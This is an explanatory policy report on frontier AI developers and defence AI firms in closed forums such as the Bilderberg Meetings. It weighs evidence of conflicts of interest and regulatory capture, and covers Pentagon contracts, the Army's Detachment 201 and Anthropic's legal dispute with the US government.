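# AI Developers and Defence AI Firms in Closed Policy Forums, and What Their Shared Presence Means for Governance

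## Closed forums, the people in them, and how to tell access from influence

A closed forum is an invitation-only meeting on public policy whose organisers publish no record of who said what. In the 2020s, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models have become familiar guests at such meetings, alongside defence AI executives and the officials who regulate both industries or buy from them. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, were both on the participant list for the Bilderberg Meeting, an annual private conference of 120 to 150 politicians, business leaders and academics, held that year in Lisbon. AI was on the agenda, but there is no public record of whether the two men spoke to each other there.

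Critics of these meetings say that the overlap creates conflicts of interest, lets industry steer the rules meant to restrain it, and shuts out independent safety researchers and organised labour. Defenders answer that officials need frank advice from the people who build the technology and are more likely to get it in private. Both sides tend to rely on guest lists, which are often the only evidence available, so it matters what a guest list can establish.

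### Kinds of forum

Closed forums differ in who controls the invitations, who covers the bill and how much the public learns afterwards.

| Kind of forum | Who invites | Who usually pays | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private club | Founders or a steering committee | Members, guests or donors | Sometimes a list of names and topics, sometimes nothing |
| Industry-run event | Companies, investors or a group they fund | Sponsors and hosts | Speeches from the main stage, but not the dinners and side meetings |
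| Official advisory body | A government or legislature | Taxpayers | Whatever the law requires, which can include notices, minutes and reports |
| Government summit | The host government | Taxpayers, sometimes with sponsors | A declaration and often a guest list, but not the leaders' discussions |

The categories overlap in practice, since ministers speak at industry events and companies sponsor summits. Official bodies vary the most in openness. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires many bodies that advise the government to have balanced membership and meet in public, but a body outside the Act's scope can work in private.

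Industry is also heavily represented in fully open settings. The European Commission invited public comments on its proposed AI Act between April and August 2021 and received 303 contributions. According to Commission figures cited in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023), 28% came from businesses and 24% from business associations, together just over half, compared with 17% from non-governmental organisations and 6% from academic and research institutions. Outsiders could count these contributions, which they cannot do at a private retreat.

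### The people in the room

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral. Defence AI firms are companies whose main or fast-growing business is AI software, drones or autonomous systems for armed forces and intelligence services. They include Palantir and Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany. Frontier developers also sell to defence ministries, so the distinction is based on a company's main business.

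Serving officials include ministers, legislators, military officers and civil servants. A government often both regulates a company and buys from it, which complicates any conversation between the two. Former regulators once held such posts, and some now work for companies they used to oversee or buy from. This movement between public office and industry is usually called the revolving door.

Critics of closed forums most often say that these forums lack independent safety voices and labour voices. An independent safety voice is a researcher or organisation that works on AI risk and is neither employed nor mainly funded by a frontier developer, which excludes safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. A labour voice is an elected or appointed representative of a trade union or other workers' organisation, so an economist who studies job losses does not count.

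### The Chatham House Rule

Many closed forums meet under the Chatham House Rule, named after a London think tank on international affairs. The Rule formally dates from 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide the research institute Resources for the Future wrote for its own events. Under Chatham House's published wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or anyone else present. Any group can adopt the Rule. Chatham House itself normally holds its events on the record, and has a stricter "off the record" option for when the Rule does not give enough protection.

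Under the Rule, a guest who hears a minister suggest a licensing scheme for AI models may write about the scheme but may not reveal that the minister suggested it or was there. Organisers who publish a list of participants disclose names that their guests may not reveal.

The argument for the Rule is that it lets people speak candidly. An official can test an idea without committing a government to it, and an executive can admit that a safety method does not work without creating a news story that helps competitors. The disadvantage is that people outside the room may later see an idea from the meeting in a bill and have no way of finding out who first proposed it.

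### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

A conflict of interest exists when someone who shapes a public decision stands to gain privately from it, even if they do nothing wrong. An adviser who owns shares in a drone manufacturer and helps an army choose drones has a conflict even if the advice is excellent. To establish the conflict, an outsider needs to know the adviser's role and financial stake, but not what the adviser said.

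Regulatory capture is a claim about the direction policy took, and it is much harder to establish than access. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in a 1971 article, where he wrote that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although almost everyone who writes about capture cites it.

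Stigler treated regulation as a product for sale. Only the state can legally coerce people, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, or fixed prices. Firms often win even though voters vastly outnumber them, because each voter loses too little from any single rule to spend time learning about it, while a firm with a lot at stake will spend money on campaign contributions and fund-raising.

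Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. He found that US states with short railway hauls set tighter limits on the weight of trucks, and inferred that railways had used the law against a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese report another explanation, that states with long hauls may be more thinly populated, which makes heavy trucks less dangerous there. Within a decade or so, the United States had also deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if incumbents acquire regulation to keep others out.

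Later writers described a wider range of methods. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed models in which firms influence regulators through revolving doors, the information they supply and coercive pressure. Goanta and colleagues draw on that review to define capture in the AI debate as the process by which regulation moves away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups. They worry about prominent academics as well as executives, because the most visible voices on AI risk may not represent most researchers in their field. The presence of a safety researcher or a union official therefore widens the range of interests in a meeting, but does not by itself make the meeting representative of the public.

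### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The quarrel is a good reason to question the son and no grounds for convicting him. In their definition, capture occurs when regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should be able to show:

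- a public interest, stated clearly enough that others can challenge it
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Defining the public interest is difficult. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld as the standard. This works well when an agency neglects to enforce a law, but less well when policy consists of voluntary commitments or a decision not to legislate. Carpenter and Moss allow other standards, such as a cost-benefit analysis, provided that the analyst states and defends the one used.

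Intent is the part of a capture claim that critics most often skip. A company may profit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because the rule also serves the public. Evidence of a motive does not prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would increasingly take the railways' view. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected the commission to favour the railways, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

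Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard of proof will miss some real capture, but they prefer that error because they believe false alarms are more common. The trade-off is harder in closed forums, where confidentiality hides the evidence of intent and action needed to meet the standard. Failing to prove capture there is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen.

Under this test, capture can also be weak or strong. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of a regulation, but the public is still better off with it than without it. In strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. Carpenter and Moss add a variant that Stigler did not foresee, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. This variant probably matters most for AI, since many of the disputed rules do not yet exist and a company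 can gain much from delay.

The test can be applied to a technology case, California's consumer privacy law of 2018. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) tells the story as a warning about AI rules, where agencies are short of technical staff and have to ask the companies how the technology works. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators rushed through a statute to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders, and the companies gained exemptions and favourable definitions. The initiative can stand for the public interest, the difference between the initiative and the statute is the shift, and the lobbying is the industry's action.

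The case is weaker than it looks, however. Californians never voted on the initiative, so whether it represented their views is open to dispute. Dickinson also grants that the law expanded users' rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is weak capture at most. Dickinson concludes that legislators should pass fewer laws aimed at particular technologies. Carpenter and Moss warn against a similar step, because a weakly captured law may still be worth having.

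### Cultural capture

Influence can also work without ordinary lobbying. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) examines why US financial regulators repeatedly made decisions in the banks' favour in the years before the crash of 2007 and 2008, often over strong objections. Kwak argues that this was partly because regulators had come to see the world as bankers did. This cultural capture works through identity, status and relationships: officials more readily accept a view from people they regard as their own kind, look up to or know socially. Kwak describes an employee of a large bank's existing regulator who told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you." The executive had mistaken the employee for one of the staff setting up a new consumer protection agency, who were visiting the bank in 2010.

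Much of the support for the theory comes from experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. In another, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. These results make it plausible that a shared weekend at an exclusive retreat would make an official feel warmer towards the other guests. They are far from showing that it would change a decision about export controls or a drone contract, and the retreat could also make executives more sympathetic to the official's concerns.

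Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people always have several reasons for what they believe, but argues that a government which guards only against bribery leaves other routes of influence unguarded. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to cultural capture as to other kinds of capture. Companies must have set out to shape officials' outlook for private gain, and the public must have lost by it. An unplanned friendship would fail this test, even if it changed a regulator's mind. Kwak uses the term more loosely, to cover influence over officials who are choosing between several defensible policies.

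Researchers have not settled on one meaning of cultural capture either. Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Cultural capture among regulators*, reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions and ten suggested mechanisms. Their definition covers social and psychological processes that align regulators' beliefs and behaviour with those of the companies they regulate and marginalise other viewpoints. They also propose 33 behavioural indicators that researchers can use to look for signs of capture. On this definition, the absence of other viewpoints is part of how cultural capture works, so the complaint about missing safety and labour voices is about more than manners.

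### From presence to harm

Some claims about closed forums are stronger than others, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Suppose a defence minister and the head of an AI company attend the same three-day retreat, and six months later the ministry buys the company's software.

1. Presence means that both were there. A participant list, a photograph, an official diary or a leaked document can show it, though lists may omit late arrivals and include people who cancelled.
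2. Opportunity means that they had a real chance to talk. The size of the meeting, the programme and the seating plan all bear on this. A lunch for twelve offers a better chance than a summit for several hundred.
3. Shared views means that the two came to agree on something that matters for policy. Their statements from before and after the retreat would help. So would a comparison with similar officials who stayed at home, because organisers may invite people who already agree.
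4. Changed policy means that the ministry did something it would not otherwise have done. That takes dated drafts, emails, testimony or procurement files, and some reason to rule out other causes such as an election, a war or ordinary lobbying.
5. Harm to the public means that the result was worse for citizens than the likely alternative. The ministry might have bought the best product at a fair price.

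Records showing that two people attended the same meeting (co-attendance) can establish the second step at most. A charge of regulatory capture requires evidence of the fourth and fifth steps, and evidence that the company intended to cause the change.

The other two criticisms need less evidence. If the minister holds shares in the company and has a say in the purchase, there is a conflict of interest whether or not the minister spoke to anyone from the company at the retreat. A complete guest list is enough to show that no union representative or independent safety researcher attended, but a critic would have to reach the fourth step to show that their absence changed a decision.

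## Contracts, partnerships and jobs that link AI developers, defence firms and government

Many of the people who meet in closed forums already do business with one another. Since late 2024, frontier developers have formed partnerships with defence AI firms, the US Defense Department has bought from both, and people have moved between all three. Contracts, press releases and financial disclosures document these ties, and outsiders can check an alleged conflict of interest against those records, which they cannot do with a guest list.

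### Partnerships and contracts

Anthropic entered defence work through Palantir. In November 2024 the two companies and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models inside Palantir's data analysis software. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) points out that companies that have mastered government contracting have a head start in this market. A developer without that experience can sell through a company that has it. From March 2025 the US defence department also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, again through partners' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

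OpenAI's first large defence partner was Anduril, which makes drones and other military hardware. The companies announced an anti-drone project on 4 December 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) calls it OpenAI's most significant move into the defence sector up to that point. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reports that OpenAI would train its models on Anduril's data about drone threats. This would give Anduril better detection software and OpenAI military data that it could not collect itself.

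In Europe, Mistral and Helsing announced a partnership at a government summit on AI in Paris on 10 February 2025 (Helsing, 2025). It focuses on vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and produce actions, such as the movements of a drone. Mistral was still promoting the work in April 2026, on a page titled *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (Mistral AI, 2026). A month later, Airbus (2026) announced a partnership with Mistral covering commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space, including highly confidential military uses.

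The largest published sums come from the Pentagon. Its Chief Digital and AI Office awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in July awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI one each with the same ceiling, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The four contracts could total $800 million, but only if the office exercises every option.

xAI reached a further agreement with the Pentagon in December 2025. OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal on 27 February 2026, within hours of the department's public break with Anthropic. In March the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This prevented Palantir from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on its Pentagon contracts.

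By then the Pentagon depended on Anthropic too. Claude was one of the few language models cleared for certain classified systems, and replacing it could take months, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). Ma (2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said discovering this reliance was a shock that led to the split.

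### Technology executives as Army officers

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists the first members as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI won its $200 million contract the same month. This does not show that Weil had any part in the award, though the timing may raise suspicion.

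The Army recruited the four before it could explain what they would do. A month later an official told Defense One (2025) that "there isn't an answer yet" about their projects, and there was little detail on how they should conduct themselves. A fuller account of the rules appears in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), where an Army spokesperson gives four safeguards:

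- Officers must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests.
- They must file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year.
- Lawyers review each task before the officers do it.
- The law bars them from the process of choosing vendors.

The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, gave Sankar as an example. In uniform, Sankar may not work on any AI programme, but he has helped the Army manage its talent.

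Military.com spoke early on to nearly two dozen anonymous sources, including defence analysts. Sources worried about the ethical boundaries between the Army and officers with a financial stake in companies that sell to it, though some officials in the Pentagon and Congress welcomed the chance to speed up innovation.

The safeguards work well against the most obvious risk, that an officer will choose their own employer's product. They are less suited to advice given while the Army is still deciding what kind of equipment it needs. The Army credits the first four officers with influencing its work on autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, among other things, and OpenAI is working with Anduril on counter-drone technology. The Army has not published who advised on what, and the officers' financial disclosures are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether those with a conflict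 of interest recused themselves. Officers who spend time with units may also learn what the Army will want to buy next, which is useful to any supplier, even if they never discuss a contract.

Miller also had to explain why the executives could not give the same advice as civilians. He told DefenseScoop that the executives wanted to serve and that units respond differently to someone in uniform. His point about the uniform fits Kwak's argument about the influence of shared identity.

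A second group joined in June 2026: Dane Knecht of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research arm and later worked at Reddit. None of them came directly from a frontier developer or a defence AI firm, so the clearest overlaps are still in the first group.

### The revolving door

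Detachment 201 lets people hold a company job and a military post at once. More often, people leave one for the other. Tarun Chhabra was coordinator for technology and national security on the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy, and is now head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to the Aspen Security Forum (2026).

Two senior British politicians have also taken jobs with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then reviewed former ministers' new jobs, advised him not to lobby the UK government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office, but it had no power to enforce this advice. George Osborne, chancellor of the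 exchequer from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI in December 2025 to lead its partnerships with national governments. He did not need the committee's advice because its remit covered only a minister's first two years out of office.

People also move from industry into government. Michael was a senior executive at Uber before joining the Pentagon in May 2025. Michael Obadal worked for Anduril before becoming under secretary of the Army. *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026) reports that Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of shares in SpaceX, Musk's space company, on the day it went public in June 2026. The Army replied that he had used an ordinary brokerage account, as any member of the public could. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the wider Defense Department, but it has no contracts with the Army and the sum is small, so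 this is at most a minor conflict of interest.

These careers bring expertise as well as contacts, and a government that refused to hire anyone from the AI industry would understand the technology less well. Contacts also don't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic employed a former White House official, held a Pentagon contract and had Palantir as a defence partner, but it still fell out with the US government more badly than any of its rivals did.

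### Anthropic's disputes with the US government

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

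Amodei had the kind of access that worries critics of closed forums. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months, and on 24 February 2026 he met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and then gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either exclude it as a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

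Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco in August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.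 The Pentagon could therefore continue to exclude Anthropic, which says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The judges disagreed most about whether a supplier's limits on use are themselves a military danger. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, makes the related argument that a company may decline the government's business, but the Pentagon faces uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

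Lin had evidence against part of this. Once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it, and its two restrictions exist only as written terms. The government also conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. This evidence answers the fear of sabotage better than it answers Katsas's worry that a model might behave unpredictably without any action by Anthropic, but that worry also applies to competitors' models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

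On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Some contractors may not wait for the outcome. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

The dispute divided both the industry and the government. OpenAI took new Pentagon business as Anthropic lost it, and Amodei told staff in a memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Yet employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. In April, while the Pentagon's designation was in force, Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House about its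 new model, Mythos, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model.

A second clash followed in June 2026, when the Trump administration cited an unspecified national security concern and barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

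A government controlled by Anthropic would hardly have done these things. They are evidence against any theory in which AI developers, defence firms and officials act as a single group, but much weaker evidence against narrower claims, such as that one company gained at another's expense or that one official had mixed motives.

### A worked example: Emil Michael and xAI

Michael's case shows how one person can link a contract, an investment and a policy position. Michael manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and owned shares in one of them, xAI, during the first months of the job. The dates below come from Michael's financial disclosures, the court record and LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations.

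| Date | Michael's role and shares | Pentagon decisions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Declares xAI shares worth $500,000 to $1 million | |
| May 2025 | Takes office | |
| July 2025 | Still owns the shares | xAI wins a contract worth up to $200 million |
| December 2025 | Receives an ethics certificate for the sale of the shares; negotiates with Anthropic | The Pentagon announces a new agreement with xAI on 22 December |
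| 9 January 2026 | Sells the shares for $5 million to $25 million | Hegseth requires "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts |
| March 2026 | Writes the memo that justifies excluding Anthropic | Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |

Each Pentagon agreement with xAI was good for its shareholders, including Michael. He also had a less direct interest in the policy position, because if the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted use and Anthropic refused, competitors such as xAI stood to win the work. For about five weeks, from early December to 9 January, Michael was negotiating with Anthropic over those terms while owning shares in xAI.

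That is a conflict of interest if Michael helped shape the decisions, though it is not necessarily illegal. US law bars officials from taking part personally and substantially in particular matters that affect their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. According to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, the Pentagon says he followed the rules. A recusal record showing that other officials handled the xAI agreements would largely answer the complaint about the contracts, but not the one about the talks with Anthropic.

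The size of the gain is also uncertain. IBTimes UK puts it at $24 million, but disclosure forms give only ranges, and the shares' value could have risen by as little as $4 million between the declaration and the sale. The Pentagon contract probably caused little of the rise, since it was worth at most $200 million and investors valued the company at well over $100 billion.

The shares are an even weaker explanation for the blacklisting. Michael had sold them seven weeks before Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic, and both outranked him and publicly took the same position. Showing that the investment changed policy would require evidence from before 9 January, such as drafts or emails in which Michael pushed for terms the Pentagon would not otherwise have demanded.

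## The Bilderberg Meetings, 2022 to 2026

The Bilderberg Meeting has brought Europeans and North Americans together almost every year since 1954. It is one of the better documented closed forums because the organisers publish a guest list. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of guests from frontier developers and defence AI firms rose from four to ten. Only one trade union leader and one independent safety researcher appear to have attended in those five years, each once.

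### How the meeting works

A steering committee of about 30 people runs Bilderberg. Members serve renewable four-year terms and, with the chair, plan the programme and choose the guests, according to Bilderberg Meetings' *Governance and funding*. Kantor's *Global Elite and its Clubs* (2022) calls the committee a "club inside a club". Nobody can apply for a place. The committee picks guests from government, business, technology, labour, civil society and academia, according to Bilderberg Meetings' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some guests come only once, while others return year after year. The organisers publish the location, the main topics and the names a few days before each meeting.

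The meeting usually lasts three or four days and takes place in a luxury hotel. The formal programme resembles an academic conference, with panels on each topic and papers by well-informed guests, but Kantor thinks the dinners and side conversations can matter more. The Chatham House Rule applies throughout. Guests do not vote or pass resolutions, and the organisers do not publish minutes or a closing statement.

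Guests formally attend as private individuals, which frees them from "the conventions of their office" and from positions agreed in advance, according to the press release that accompanies the *2025 Bilderberg Meeting Participant List*. People in high office find it hard to separate their private and official roles. Finland's presidential office announced Alexander Stubb's attendance in the same way as any other presidential trip, in *President Stubb to visit Washington, D.C.* (2026). An army secretary who learns something useful from a supplier at the meeting will still know it after returning to work.

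The published lists are good evidence of who came, but they are not complete. In 2023 Sweden's chief negotiator for NATO membership was reportedly at the Lisbon venue but not on the list. The Guardian's *China haunts Bilderberg talks as usual suspects plot world domination* (2025) reports that the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, came to the welcome dinner in Stockholm in 2025. He was not on that year's list.

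### Five years of guest lists

The table counts people by the job printed beside their name on Bilderberg's list, using these rules:

- Frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Microsoft and smaller AI companies are left out.
- Defence AI firms include drone makers, but not older arms companies such as Saab and Thales.
- Former regulators are people who used to enforce rules against technology companies. Counting every former minister or official would fill the column each year.
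- Independent safety voices and labour voices must have no job at an AI company.

| Meeting | Frontier developers | Defence AI firms | Former regulators | Independent safety voices | Labour voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2022 | 3: Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Yann LeCun (Meta) | 1: Alex Karp (Palantir) | None | None | 1: Mary Kay Henry (Service Employees International Union) |
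| Lisbon, 2023 | 2: Altman, Hassabis | 1: Karp | None found | None found | None found |
| Madrid, 2024 | 3: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Hassabis, Arthur Mensch (Mistral) | 2: Karp, Palmer Luckey (Anduril) | None | 1: Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) | None |
| Stockholm, 2025 | 3: Jack Clark (Anthropic), Hassabis, Mensch | 3: Karp, Brian Schimpf (Anduril), Gundbert Scherf (Helsing) | None | None | None |
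| Washington, 2026 | 4: Clark, Hassabis, Mensch, Alexandr Wang (Meta) | 6: Karp, Schimpf, Scherf, Uwe Horstmann (Stark), Iryna Terekh (Fire Point), Adam Bartosiewicz (WB Group) | 1: Margrethe Vestager | None | None |

The 2024 names come from the Bilderberg Meetings website, and the 2022 and 2025 names come from copies of the official lists, including *List of Participants* for 2022. For 2023, Altman's entry comes from Nouveau Monde's *Bilderberg 2023*, a French translation of the list, and the other AI executives' entries come from Fox Business' *Big names in AI to convene at secretive Bilderberg meeting*. The entries marked "none found" are based on a check of guests from eight countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, who made up most of the list that year.

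Most of the growth came from defence AI firms, which went from one guest to six, while frontier developers went from three to four. The topics also shifted towards defence. In 2023 the organisers listed AI as a subject on its own. The 2025 programme included "AI, Deterrence and National Security" and "Defence Innovation and Resilience", and the 2026 programme included both AI and the future of warfare.

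Leaving out Microsoft understates the AI industry's presence at the meetings. The company had at least one executive at every meeting and two in 2025, its chief executive Satya Nadella and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman. OpenAI has not appeared on a participant list since Altman attended in 2023. Elon Musk's company xAI does not appear on the lists for 2024, 2025 or 2026.

In 2022, Henry led a union of about two million service workers in North America. The following year, Bilderberg Meetings' *69th Bilderberg Meeting to take place 18 - 21 May in Lisbon, Portugal* (2023) still listed "labour" among the fields from which guests came. The 2025 press release used almost the same sentence but omitted "labour", and that year's list included no union leader. Employers were better represented. In 2026, the chair and the chief executive of Ibec, Ireland's main business lobby, attended, as did the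 president of the Polish Business Roundtable.

Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists and a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, attended the 2024 meeting in Madrid. The closest case in 2025 was Kate Crawford, a well-known critic of the AI industry, but she is not counted here because she worked for Microsoft Research as well as the University of Southern California.

These numbers are small enough that one acceptance or refusal could change them. The lists also show who attended, not who was invited, so OpenAI, a union leader or a safety researcher may have declined. The evidence for exclusion is strongest for labour, because it has been absent for several years and the organisers have changed their description of the guests.

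### Washington, April 2026

The 72nd meeting took place at the Salamander hotel in Washington from 9 to 12 April 2026. The organisers announced 128 participants from 23 countries. A copy of the guest list circulated online as a leak, although Bilderberg had already published the names. The copy has 129 entries, one more than the official total, possibly because it lists the Dutch king and queen separately. A separate reproduction of the official list has the same American, British, French and German guests. These include every AI and defence executive in the table except those from Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of drones and missiles, and WB Group, a Polish defence company.

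The ten guests from frontier developers and defence AI firms made up about 8% of the participants. The total rises to twelve with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, who now runs Thinking Machines Lab.

Many of the other guests buy military equipment or shape the rules for AI. They included US Army secretary Daniel Driscoll, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, US Indo-Pacific commander Samuel Paparo, EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius, Swedish defence minister Pål Jonson and NATO secretary general Mark Rutte. A drone company could have met several potential customers in one weekend, though whether any of them discussed business is unknown.

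Clark's presence suggests that the guests are not a single bloc. Five weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, he was in the same hotel as Driscoll, who works under the defence secretary.

Vestager is the only former regulator in the table. As the EU's competition commissioner until 2024, she imposed some of the largest fines in the bloc's history on Google. She appears on the 2026 list as chair of the Technical University of Denmark, so she is not an example of the revolving door. Her experience could have helped her challenge the AI companies in the room or advise them.

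### Who pays, and who chooses the guests

Bilderberg charges no attendance fee. Guests pay for their own travel and rooms, and annual contributions from steering committee members cover a small secretariat. Committee members from the host country are responsible for hospitality. When the meeting is in the United States, much of the money comes through a non-profit, American Friends of Bilderberg.

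Three technology billionaires with defence interests gave most of what the non-profit received in recent years, according to Friedman (2026), in *California funding pours into Bilderberg despite tech elites fleeing the state*. Two of them, Karp and Peter Thiel, co-founded Palantir. The third, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google and later started a drone company. Friedman took these sums from the non-profit's tax filings:

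| Donor | Gifts to American Friends of Bilderberg |
|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Well over $1 million in a decade, including $500,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2024 |
| Eric Schmidt | $900,000 between 2015 and 2024, including $500,000 in 2024 |
| Palantir | $300,000 in 2017 and $300,000 in 2019 |
| Alex Karp | More than $350,000 between 2015 and 2024 |

The gifts total at least $2.85 million, slightly less than the non-profit spent in 2022 alone. That year it hosted a meeting, spent more than $3 million and lost $1.32 million. Friedman suggests that the 2024 gifts from Thiel and Schmidt covered most of that loss. The filings for 2025 and 2026 were not yet public when guests arrived in Washington, so it was unclear who was paying for that meeting.

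All three men have also sat on the steering committee for years. The Bilderberg Meetings website has a committee list from before co-chair Victor Halberstadt died in 2024. It includes the three men, Nadella, and the editors of Bloomberg and The Economist. It includes no trade unionist or independent AI researcher. Thiel did not attend the 2026 meeting.

One innocent explanation for the gifts is that Bilderberg's rules make American committee members responsible for the costs of an American meeting, and these members are among the richest. The arrangement still gives a military supplier an unusual position. Palantir's chief executive helps choose the guests for a meeting that he and his company have helped fund, and some of those guests run armed forces that buy software. But Karp is one of about 30 committee members, and nobody has produced evidence that a donation secured a particular guest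 or topic.

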